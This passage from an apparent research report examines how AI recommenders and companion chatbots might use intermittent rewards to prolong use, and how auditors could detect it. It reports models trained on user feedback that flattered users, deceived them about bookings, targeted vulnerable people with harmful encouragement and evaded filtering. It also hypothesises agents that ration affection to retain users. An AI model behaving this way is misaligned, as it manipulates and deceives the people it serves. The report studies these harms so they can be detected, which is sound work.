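If every reply is warm, the user's expectation rises from 0 to 0.5 after the first reply and to 0.75 after the second. Only these two replies get a click each, because the user then comes to expect warmth. If the agent alternates between warm and cool replies, each cool reply lowers the expectation again. It settles at about 0.33 before each warm reply, so the warm reply exceeds it by 0.67 and gets a click. Over 100 replies, constant warmth produces 2 clicks and alternation produces 50.

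Only a system that counts clicks over the whole conversation has an incentive to alternate warm and cool replies, because a cool reply never immediately earns more than a warm one. But the gain would vanish if the user also clicked thumbs-down whenever a reply fell at least 0.3 short of expectations, since alternation would then earn 50 thumbs-downs as well. Alternation works only on people who reward pleasant surprises more than they punish disappointments, which is much the same asymmetry that a bunched video feed needs.

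A company can select versions of a companion by retention, without any ratings, and repeated A/B tests could shape the companion much as they could a video feed. Suppose one version is always warm, while another happens to be affectionate on some days and distant on others. If 30% of users stay with the steady version for a month and 31% stay with the inconsistent one, the company keeps the inconsistent one and builds the next versions from it. The steady version might have had much better ratings, in which case a company selecting by ratings would have kept it instead.

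An agent could also learn when to be warm. A chatbot can read the current conversation, and often notes from earlier ones, for signs that someone is losing interest. If warmth is most effective at bringing people back at that point, and training rewards the agent when they return, it could learn to be warmest to users who seem likely to leave and to neglect those who are sure to stay. The program that steered players between two squares learned to use smiley faces in a similar way.

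That program had only 25 rewards to place on each square, but a chatbot can express warmth without limit or expense, so two of the usual reasons for bunching rewards are missing. An agent could still have reason to bunch its affection if affection satisfies people and they then log off, or if constant affection loses its value. Both are plausible for praise in particular, since a compliment means less from someone who compliments everything. If neither is true, an agent trained for the long run should be warm all the time.

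### What training on feedback has produced so far

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report the closest experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They ran the ratings cycle on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through, because those replies earned good ratings.

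The researchers then made the users more realistic. In the therapy setting, only 2% would reward harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background information and give harmful encouragement only to them. In the basic version, this information implied that a person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without such hints. Standard tests for sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering people at the expense of accuracy) and for toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

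Adaptive rationing would require this kind of targeting, so the result makes it more credible. But the model in the therapy setting gave susceptible users approval every time. It could hardly have learned to ration approval, because each conversation ended after one reply. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They attributed this to unstable training, so the finding is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

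Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data was less effective than the researchers expected. When they used another model to do this in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of making them. A developer who filtered out an agent's sulks might similarly end up with milder behaviour that is harder to spot.

Later work has mostly counted manipulative replies instead of tracing their causes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that DarkBench, a benchmark, found manipulative patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models, and that a simulation of more than 157,000 turns found systematic safety failures related to depression, addiction and suicide. Such counts are useful, but an agent that showed affection only intermittently could still score well on them, because the problem would lie in the timing of its replies and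 each one would look harmless.

The best-known case in a real product is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the A/B tests looked good and OpenAI released the update.

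When a large developer gave more weight to clicks on individual replies, its system became more approving of everybody, as the click-by-click argument predicts. Users in the A/B tests had liked the flattering version, so such tests may not reveal this problem.

### What developers say they optimise for

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It added that it does pay attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. But return visits are as ambiguous a sign here as they were for JD.com's recommender, and choosing versions by return rates could favour those that ration rewards. OpenAI did not explain how much return rates influence which version it releases.

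The same post announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Joshi and colleagues object that the pop-up shows "keep chatting" as a large black button and the option to leave as small plain text. OpenAI also has a safety reason to want breaks. 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots* quotes the company's admission that safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

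Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing is engaging. In principle, this rules out rationed affection. Like OpenAI's post, the constitution states aims, and outsiders cannot check whether the training signals match them.

Chai Research has been much more open about optimising for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues trained a model to predict from user behaviour which replies would keep people talking. The chatbot then drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The scores applied to single replies, so this method would not teach a chatbot to ration rewards either. Two years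 later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them, so an openly stated engagement objective does not reliably predict that behaviour.

### The case that constant approval is the bigger hazard

An intermittent schedule withholds the reward some of the time, but a sycophantic chatbot rarely withholds approval. If approval keeps people talking, the main danger would be that it never runs out, and a slot machine would be the wrong comparison. This is consistent with learning theory, since people who can choose tend to prefer a steady reward to an erratic one for as long as it lasts, and a chatbot's approval can last indefinitely.

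Heavy users' reports fit this reading better. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments, from 14 forums, in which people described their own addictive use. The team at the University of British Columbia (UBC) included both researchers from the 2025 interface study. They found a common thread in users being able to get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort, which they named the AI Genie.

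The new paper classified 125 entries as escapist roleplay, 86 as attachment to a companion and 13 as compulsive question-asking. The features linked to these types included customisation (22 entries), agreeableness (13) and instant answers (2). The 2025 list of suspected features had included agreeable replies, fast answers and varying answers, but the new paper does not report varying answers as a contributing feature. One person mentioned the unmatched variety of new responses, which could reflect a taste for novelty as easily as a response to uncertain reward.

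This evidence is only suggestive. A variable-ratio schedule can work on a gambler who doesn't know what one is, so users might not mention unpredictability even if it mattered. The counts are also small, and the researchers had searched for posts about addiction. UBC Science's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that the genie-like quality is "fuelling AI addiction", but self-selected posts cannot establish a cause.

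A trial could settle the matter by giving some people steady warmth and others the same amount at unpredictable moments. The largest trial so far instead varied how people communicated with the chatbot and what kind of conversation they had. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or free conversation.

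People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. Those who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where they started on these measures. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so something else could have caused both the use and the loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and most participants used it for little more than the required five minutes, far less than people describe on Reddit.

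For a given amount of daily use, people given the engaging voice became less dependent than people given text, which is some evidence against the view that more warmth means more dependence. However, the voice itself increased use, and holding constant something that the treatment has changed can distort the estimate. Still, the result suggests that a friendly tone is not the whole problem, since a chatbot can sound warm without agreeing with everything.

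The interviews by Chen and Hiniker contain both patterns. One woman turned to her companion more often because she could count on him to take her side, but she also said he repeatedly asked whether she really loved him and refused to believe her when she swore she did. The researchers report that some companions made their love conditional on the user's investment in the relationship. This is the closest the literature comes to showing rationed affection, but the evidence is a few people's memories and selected screenshots. A model trained on many romance novels could also produce an insecure boyfriend without being trained to retain users.

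A companion's warmth can also disappear by accident. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) complained to a companion, "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you". The study does not establish why they had stopped. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, describes someone who had a panic attack on finding the site down. It also reports that a model update had changed a companion's familiar personality. An outage, a software update and a deliberate withdrawal of affection may feel much the same to the user.

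The evidence so far is stronger for constant approval as a hazard than for rationed warmth. A common training method is known to produce constant approval, it has appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and heavy users describe it. The theory behind rationed warmth is coherent, but only a few anecdotes support it. An agent could do both if it agreed with everything a person said but declared love only when they seemed about to leave.

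### Claims about dopamine

None of the chatbot studies described here measured dopamine, but several papers treat its link to unpredictable answers as known. Joshi and colleagues repeat the 2025 claim that unpredictable answers trigger a dopamine response, and cite the interface study for it, although that study offered a hypothesis about interfaces rather than a finding about users. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* cites the AI Genie paper for the idea that varying answers reinforce use, but that paper only mentions the idea as earlier work.

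Other papers are more cautious. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* draws an analogy between unpredictable replies and variable-ratio reinforcement. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* calls its dopamine loop "hypothesized". The paper's evidence is the grief and anger that Replika users expressed online when the company removed erotic roleplay, but people may grieve as much for a reliable pleasure as for an unpredictable one. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that companion apps may not rely on dopamine-driven rewards, but they did not measure such rewards.

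An assessor can judge a product exploitative without settling what happens in users' brains. If a company has its agent withhold warmth in a way that prolongs use, and users regret it, the product is exploitative.

### What would show that an agent had learned to ration rewards

A moody chatbot is not enough, since random draws, clumsy updates and badly written characters all produce moods. A convincing demonstration would need four findings:

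- The agent's warmth varies by more than the user's own messages and the temperature setting can explain.
- The variation follows what the user is likely to do next. For example, the agent becomes warmer when someone is about to leave, and cooler once they have settled back in.
- A copy of the model trained on the same data, but without credit for later ratings or return visits, does not behave this way.
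- People come back more often to the rationing version than to one that spreads the same total warmth evenly.

The comparison between copies matters most because it shows whether a pattern came from training on later use or whether the model picked it up from novels or its instructions. To check for the last finding, researchers should count visits over several weeks. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot may indicate dependence better than session length does.

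As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have found all four in any chatbot, deployed or experimental. Researchers could start without a company's help by repeating the experiment by Williams and colleagues with simulated users who get used to praise and who may or may not return over many sessions. If the model learned to ration its praise, that would show the mechanism can work on users built to respond to it. A developer would still have to train and compare the two copies to find out whether it has happened to real people.

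## Auditing a live system

Training two copies of a system to compare them is expensive, so an assessor should start with the company's documents and logs. The same steps work for feeds, chatbots and betting apps. They require access to internal records, which regulators can sometimes demand but outsiders rarely get.

### Objectives, release metrics and reward events

The assessor needs the formula for the training objective, including its weights and how far into the future it counts results, because only a long-run objective can reward a ranker for holding good items back.

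The metrics that managers use to approve releases matter as much, and past decisions are better evidence of those metrics than policy documents are. Suppose that in 12 of a company's last 40 A/B tests, one version had better retention and the other had higher user satisfaction. If the company launched the version with better retention in 11 of those 12 tests, retention is its real objective, even if its published principles put satisfaction first.

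The next step is to define a reward event, meaning something users value that follows only some of their actions. In a video feed, it might be a video the user is glad to have seen. Logs show what users watched but not whether they were glad, so the assessor should ask a random sample of users to rate videos just after watching them, then find the logged behaviour that best predicts a high rating. The reward event can't be defined by whether the user stayed in the app, because rewards would then prolong use by definition.

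The log should list each user's actions in order, with the time, the stake and whether a reward followed. It should also include the items the system could have shown but didn't. Companies may not keep records of these items for long, but without them auditors can't tell whether a feed withheld good videos or had none to show.

### Estimating the schedule

The most useful number is the chance of a reward on the nth action since the last one:

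h(n) = rewards on the nth action ÷ times the user reached an nth action without a reward

If h(n) is 20% for every n, rewards arrive at random, as on a slot machine. If it is zero for the first four actions and 100% on the fifth, the user is on a fixed-ratio schedule. If it starts at 40% and falls to 5%, rewards come in bursts. To distinguish ratio from interval schedules, the assessor compares occasions when the user took the same number of actions over different lengths of time. On an interval schedule, waiting longer raises the chance of a reward.

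Pooling all users' data can show bursts of rewards that no user experienced. Suppose half the users always have a 40% chance of a reward and the other half always have a 10% chance. With equal numbers of gaps between rewards from each half, the pooled h(1) is 25%. By the fifth action, most of the gaps from the 40% group have already ended, so the pooled h(5) is only 15%. The assessor therefore has to estimate a schedule for each user. One user's data may be too sparse for a precise estimate, since even 100 observations of a 20% chance leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A multilevel model helps by combining each user's own record with information from similar users.

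A cruder check is to count the rewards in blocks of 20 actions. If each action has an independent 20% chance of a reward, the count averages 4 per block, with a variance of 20 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2. A variance of 8 would suggest that rewards come in bursts, while a variance of 0.5 would suggest that they follow a regular schedule.

A gambling laboratory can certify a slot machine's odds before anyone plays it, but a ranking model's schedule may change whenever the company retrains the model, so the assessor should repeat the estimate after each major release.

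### Do the rewards follow predicted departure?

Many companies predict which users are about to leave. The assessor can use the predictions the company made before each reward to compare users who were equally far from their last reward. If the chance of a good video is 8% for users the company expects to stay and 16% for those it expects to lose, the odds may be adaptive. But the groups could differ in other ways. For example, new users may be more likely to leave, and also easier to please because they haven't yet seen the most popular videos.

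The assessor can settle this by replaying old requests with the same user history and available videos, changing only the departure score, and checking whether the order of the videos changes. A ranker that doesn't receive such a score may still get the same information from shorter sessions or longer gaps between visits, so the assessor should vary those inputs too. A similar replay works for a betting app's bonuses or a chatbot's warmth.

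The assessor should check whether the system withholds good videos from users who seem certain to stay, since giving a departing user a good one isn't harmful in itself. This means checking, for each poor video those users were shown, whether the system had a better one available that it predicted they would like.

### Three experiments

Logs can show that rewards and use go together, but only an experiment can show that the schedule keeps people there.

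To test whether showing good items in bursts harms users, the company randomly assigns them to the product's usual order or to one that spaces the same good items evenly. If ten videos in every fifty are good, the even version shows one good video in every five. A third group could get the good videos as soon as they are available, because regular spacing may itself prolong use. Users who leave early will miss some of the good videos, so the assessor should compare everyone by assigned group, including those who left. The outcomes are total use, return visits and regret over several weeks. This experiment is easier to justify ethically because it removes a suspected harm from some users and adds none for the others.

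An audit can show one group of users the odds in plain words, such as "about 1 in 5 attempts gives a picture people keep", and hide them from another. A short quiz shows how many understood. Suppose spending falls by 4% in the group that saw the odds, but only 40% of its members understood them. If the message had no effect on the rest, and those who understood would otherwise have spent as much as everyone else, their spending fell by about 10% (0.04 ÷ 0.4). Comparing only the people who passed the quiz with the whole other group would be a mistake, since careful readers may spend less anyway.

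**Simulated users with and without a bias.** The assessor trains one policy on simulated users who misperceive chance and another on otherwise identical users who don't. Suppose a shopping assistant can give each customer either a $1 credit or a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of $100, which cost the company the same on average. Under the formula fitted to Tversky and Kahneman's students, a customer with γ = 0.61 values the ticket at about $3.70, while a customer who values money the same way but has γ = 1 values it at about 53 cents. If customers return more often the more they value a gift, the first policy should learn to give tickets and the second to give credits.

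The assessor then runs each policy on the other population. If the tickets bring back only the biased customers, the gain depended on the bias. For a feed, the assessor could instead simulate users who learn more from good surprises than from disappointments. The experiment shows what an objective would reward if people had the bias, but it can't show that real customers have it.

### How many users, and which ones

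Suppose 50% of users continue a session past the twentieth video, and the assessor wants to detect a rise to 52%. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size), the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2496) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 9,800

So the experiment needs about 10,000 users per group. Ten thousand sessions from 500 people would not be enough, because one person's sessions resemble each other. If each person contributes 20 sessions, and sessions from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 sessions provide about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. The simplest solution is to pick one session at random from each user.

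Even a large experiment can miss harm concentrated in a few people. Suppose bursts raise continuation from 50% to 90% for 2% of users and do nothing to the rest. The average rises by only 0.8 percentage points, and a test with 10,000 users per group would miss it about four times in five. Detecting it reliably would take about 61,000 per group. If the assessor knew in advance who the vulnerable users were and tested only them, 17 per group would be enough by the same calculation.

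The assessor should therefore name the groups most at risk before seeing the results. These may include minors, people who use the product at night, people who have set themselves limits and the biggest spenders. Testing every group that comes to mind risks false alarms, because 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. An assessor who wants to explore can search for affected groups in half the data and test them in the other half.

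### Measuring harm apart from use

Heavy use is easy to count, and companies and regulators both tend to rely on it. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* describes a similar preliminary finding from July 2026 about Instagram and Facebook. Night-time use by children is a reasonable warning sign, but frequent opening is weaker evidence because someone may open an app repeatedly while arranging to meet a friend.

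Four other measures come closer to harm:

- **Regret.** Ask a random sample of users the next day whether they wish they had stopped sooner. People who have quit should get the survey too, since they may regret their use the most.
- **Failed attempts to stop.** Count users who dismiss their own timer and carry on, delete the app and reinstall it within a week, or tell a chatbot goodbye several times before leaving.
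- **Spending beyond the user's own limit.** Ask people for a monthly limit before they start, then record how often and by how much they exceed it. Someone who raises the limit in the middle of a losing session should count as exceeding it.
- **Lost sleep.** Look for late sessions followed by an early start, and compare them with the same person's usual nights. A fixed cut-off at midnight would flag every night-shift worker. Logs from one app can't show when someone slept, so a short sleep diary from some users is worth the trouble.

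The assessor should compare these measures between the randomised groups. If regret is equally common under both schedules, people may dislike the product for some reason other than the schedule.

### Ways an audit can mislead

People often use a redesigned product more for a week or two because it is new. Habit can also hide a real effect during this time, since people used to intermittent rewards are slow to change their behaviour when the rewards change. A week-long experiment could therefore overstate or understate the effect of the redesign. The assessor should plot the difference between the old and new versions week by week for at least a month, and look separately at new users, who are not used to the old reward schedule.

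A bad definition of reward can hide the schedule. Suppose every tenth video is excellent, and the assessor's definition counts 80% of excellent videos as rewards, but also 10% of the others. Of every 100 videos, it correctly counts 8 and wrongly counts 9. More than half of the recorded rewards are false, and a regular schedule looks close to random. Repeating the analysis with a second definition and checking both against users' ratings would reveal the problem.

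Simulated users reflect their designer's assumptions. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes a simple example of a viewer whose attention halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the last video. Watch time is attention multiplied by quality. With videos of quality 1, attention settles at 2 and the viewer watches for 2 units per video. If quality alternates between 2 and 0, the average quality is still 1 but watch time falls to 1.33. With four videos of quality 2 followed by four of quality 0, it rises to 2.24. The same simulated viewer therefore makes bursts of good videos look useless or profitable depending on their length, and the equations don't show which is true of people. Dean and colleagues also point out that most simulators leave out how creators respond to a recommender, so they treat the supply of videos as fixed.

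Language models can simulate more talkative users, but they are bad at simulating users who leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At chosen points, a language model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Among people who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that the customer could lose interest made the simulated customers less eager overall, but the model then understated the interest of people who did buy. This is a serious flaw for an audit of retention, where the main outcome is whether people leave.

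*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and likewise found the simulators too cooperative and too positive in their feedback. But in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users made AI agents look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so an assessor can't correct the results by subtracting a constant.

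*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment on simulated users can suffer from confounding, as an observational study does, even with random assignment. If a prompt mentions the odds, for example, the model may simulate a person who is more cautious as well as better informed. A simulator that gets the average right may still leave out the few people who can't stop. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) therefore compares the whole range of behaviour, by sorting real and simulated users' actions into clusters and checking how common each cluster is in the two groups.

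### Can language models stand in for gamblers?

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, tested how six language models gamble. Each model was given $100 to play a slot machine with a 30% chance of tripling the stake, so every bet lost 10% on average. With a fixed bet of $10, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1% of games, depending on the model. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games.

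The models also seemed to chase losses. Lee and colleagues measured this as the increase in the share of its balance that a model bet after losing, counting any decrease as zero. After one loss, the share rose by 58% with variable bets and by 10% with fixed bets. The rise with fixed bets occurred only because the balance had shrunk, since a $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11.1% of $90. An assessor who uses this measure on human players should therefore also check the stake in dollars.

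A follow-up on one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, tested the freedom to choose a stake separately from the freedom to change it. The bankruptcy rate was 2% when the researchers fixed the stake at $70 and 5% when the model chose a stake once and kept it. It rose to 85% when the model could choose again each round, still with a maximum of $70. Part of the gap arose because the model often stopped early, or didn't bet at all, when it couldn't change the stake.

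A language model is still no substitute for a human gambler. The main experiments had no human players for comparison, and "addiction-like" in the paper describes a betting pattern, with no claim that the models feel craving. Results also ranged from 5% to 72% across models, so an assessor could get almost any answer by choosing the model.

Language models also gamble differently from people. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 Americans chose between the same gambles. Among the leading models tested, the closest match to the human choices had a correlation of only 0.42. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect expected-value calculator, compared with 0.14 for people. The study used just three basic pairs of gambles, picked to bring out human departures from expected value, so the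 exact figures may not carry over to other choices. Still, a simulated gambler that rarely misperceives chance is useless for testing whether a product exploits misperception.

The Gwangju study is more useful as a source of ideas to test on people. If the freedom to change the stake after a loss causes most of the harm, customers who have to fix their stake at the start of a session should lose less than those who don't. A betting company could test this by imposing the rule on some of its customers.

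### What outsiders can learn

An outsider can create test accounts, follow a script and record what the feed serves. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) improves on this by cloning accounts. The study built up one viewing history on TikTok's mobile app and copied it, so the accounts started out the same and differed only in what they did next. An assessor could have one clone behave like a user who is losing interest and another like a loyal user, then compare how often each is shown good videos.

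Results from test accounts go out of date, though. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits, which took about nine person-months, and found that the feed had changed considerably in three years. Test accounts also can't show whether a person would enjoy a video or regret an evening spent watching, so the assessor has to guess which videos would count as rewards.

Auditors can use data donated by real people. *AutoLike* (2025) describes earlier work in which 347 TikTok users handed over their records, including how much of each video they watched. Such records can be enough to estimate schedules, at least for the kind of person who volunteers. Volunteers could also install a browser extension that reorders a website's feed, which would allow a small version of the first experiment. With 347 people split into two groups, it could reliably detect only changes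 of about 15 percentage points or more, while a company can measure far smaller ones.

The law may eventually give auditors more access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give vetted researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists data that researchers may request, including individual viewing histories, data used for personalisation and the results of A/B tests. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal. The A/B test results could be the most valuable of these, because a company that has tested different notification timings may already have run the first experiment without thinking of it as research on exploitation.

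Researchers' access to platform data has been slow. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened in October 2025, as they describe in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). About 80 working days later, they received a rejection for failing five of seven criteria, including proof that they were researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. That September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported a keynote by the social scientist Katrin Weller, who said that regulators had not yet approved any request for non-public data.

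A separate part of Article 40 covers public data, but the literature reviewed in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) suggests that researchers receive different data from what ordinary users see. A taskforce concluded that British researchers also face significant barriers, and Gardener (2026) announced its report in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

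*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine, making it the first chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules. It has four months from the end of August to comply. A companion app with two million European users would still be exempt from those rules.

Very large services must also assess their own risks, pay for independent audits and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a searchable library of the published assessments and audits, but warns that these documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. An assessor can use them to see which risks a company has recognised, then ask for the underlying data.

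| Question | Test accounts | Donated data | Article 40 data | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What schedule do real users face? | No | Yes, for volunteers | Yes | Yes |
| Did the system hold back better items? | No | No | Only if logs include them | Yes |
| Do rewards follow predicted departure? | Rough signs | Rough signs | Possibly | Yes |
| Does the schedule prolong use? | No | Large effects only, with an extension | From past A/B tests | Yes |
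| Does the pattern disappear under another objective? | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the company can retrain its own system or run a large experiment inside its own app. A regulator that orders such a test should decide beforehand which outcomes to measure and how to analyse them, and should receive the raw results, so that the company can't report only the favourable ones.

### A verdict on an invented feed

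Magpie is an invented short-video app. Its ranker is scored on watch time and return visits within a week, and its managers approve releases on 28-day retention. The assessor defines a reward as a video that users rate 4 or 5 out of 5, and finds that saves and repeat viewings predict those ratings well.

In the logs, users get a favourite about once every ten videos. But the chance is only 4% on each of the first eight videos after a favourite, and 23% on each later video until the next one. A rule against showing similar videos in a row could explain this, so the assessor checks what else was available. For 60% of the non-favourites among those first eight videos, Magpie had an unseen video on a different subject that its model scored higher for that user. In a replay of old requests, strengthening only the signs that the user was about to leave made Magpie show a favourite sooner 30% of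 the time.

For the first experiment, Magpie assigns 10,000 users to its usual order and another 10,000 to an order that places the same favourites at regular intervals. In the fourth week, 52% of the first group continue past the twentieth video in a randomly chosen session, compared with 50% of the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points.

Before the experiment, the assessor had identified users who set themselves a daily time limit as being at risk. They make up 8% of users, or 800 in each group, and account for almost all of the difference. Among them, 75% continue under the usual order and 50% under the regular one. Under the usual order, 40% exceed their limit on most days, compared with 30% under the regular order, and 33% say the next day that they wish they had stopped sooner, compared with 25%. Other users show no detectable difference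 in regret.

In the second experiment, Magpie tells half of another 20,000 users that about one video in ten is likely to be a favourite. Most can repeat the figure afterwards, but continuation changes by only −0.3 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.1. In the third, a policy trained on simulated users who learn more from good surprises than from bad ones delays favourites much as Magpie does. A policy trained on unbiased users shows them straight away. This result fits the other evidence but adds little, because the assessor built the bias into the simulated users. Retraining Magpie's real ranker without credit for return visits is more informative, because the chance of a favourite then stays near 10% throughout.

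Magpie exploits intermittent reward. It delays good videos, the delay keeps some people watching, and they regret it. The assessor has no grounds to conclude that Magpie exploits misperception of chance, because knowing the odds made no detectable difference. Labelling the odds would therefore do little for the users at risk. Magpie should stop rewarding its ranker for return visits and then repeat the first experiment. An outsider with a few hundred donated histories could have found the long gaps between favourites, but not the better videos that Magpie was holding back.

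## What loot box rules have tried and what they achieved

Loot boxes combine a stake, a random prize and odds that the seller controls, so they resemble several of the AI products described earlier. Governments have tried bans, published odds, age ratings and voluntary codes, and researchers have checked whether companies complied. Leon Xiao, a legal scholar at City University of Hong Kong, and his co-authors did much of this checking. They share their data and often register their methods in advance. But Xiao also campaigns for stricter rules, so his counts of how many companies complied deserve more weight than his policy recommendations.

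### Why most gambling laws miss loot boxes

Most gambling laws apply only when there is a stake, an element of chance and a prize worth money. A player who pays $3 for a random outfit for a game character has staked money on chance, but usually can't sell the outfit. Baroness Twycross gave the British government's position in *Gambling* (2026), telling Parliament that loot box prizes have no monetary value, that players cannot cash them out, and that the law therefore does not treat loot boxes as gambling.

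Some games let players trade what they win. *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that players of three popular games on Steam, an online store for PC games, had traded items 1.45 billion times, for a total of over $1 billion. According to *Lex Loot Boxes* (Xiao, 2024), some Austrian courts have ordered refunds for loot boxes with tradable prizes, though others have not. A Spanish draft law of 2024 would ban only this kind for under-18s. Xiao objects that tradable prizes do not make a loot box obviously more harmful, and a child can overspend whether or not the prizes can be traded.

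Courts can also interpret "value" broadly. In 2018, a US federal appeals court held that the virtual chips sold in the app Big Fish Casino were a "thing of value" under Washington State law because players needed them to keep playing, even though they could not cash them in.

### Bans

A game counts as gambling under Belgian law if players pay, chance decides what they get, and some results count as a win and others as a loss, even if players cannot sell the prize. In 2018, the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes met this definition and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them. Simmons & Simmons' *New loot box gambling regulations 2023* explains that companies could not get permission either, because no Belgian gambling licence covers loot boxes.

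For *Breaking Ban* (2023), Xiao played the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in mid-2022 and found that 82 still sold loot boxes despite the country's ban. Among games rated suitable for 12-year-olds, the share was 80.2%. He had decided in advance that a rate of 2% or less would show that the ban had eliminated loot boxes, and that a rate below 50% would show a real reduction from the 65% he expected without a ban. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) reports that later research put the rate in Western countries at about 80%, which is similar to Belgium's.

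The ban did have some effect. The makers of Diablo Immortal, for example, decided not to release it in Belgium. But when a game drops off the list of the 100 highest-grossing games because its company withdrew it, another takes its place, which may also have loot boxes. Some games blocked purchases from Belgium, but players could get around this with a virtual private network, which hides their location.

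The regulator lacked the resources to enforce Belgium's ban on paid loot boxes. In December 2024, it admitted that the ban had been hard to enforce and concluded that a ban was "not desirable", according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*. A month later, an Antwerp court confirmed in a case against Apple that paid loot boxes are illegal in Belgium. The court also referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, but the parties settled before it answered them.

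The Dutch regulator targeted only loot boxes with tradable prizes. It imposed penalties of up to €10 million on Electronic Arts over the random packs of players in its FIFA football games. In March 2022, the country's highest administrative court overturned the penalties because it considered the packs part of a larger game of skill, not a separate game of chance. The maker of an AI product could try a similar defence if chance played a small part in an otherwise useful product.

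Japan acted against only one design, "complete gacha", in which players who collected a full set of random items won a special prize. In May 2012, Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency announced that this design broke an existing rule against prizes for collecting sets of cards, and the big mobile game companies dropped it. Ordinary gacha, in which players pay for a random item, remained legal.

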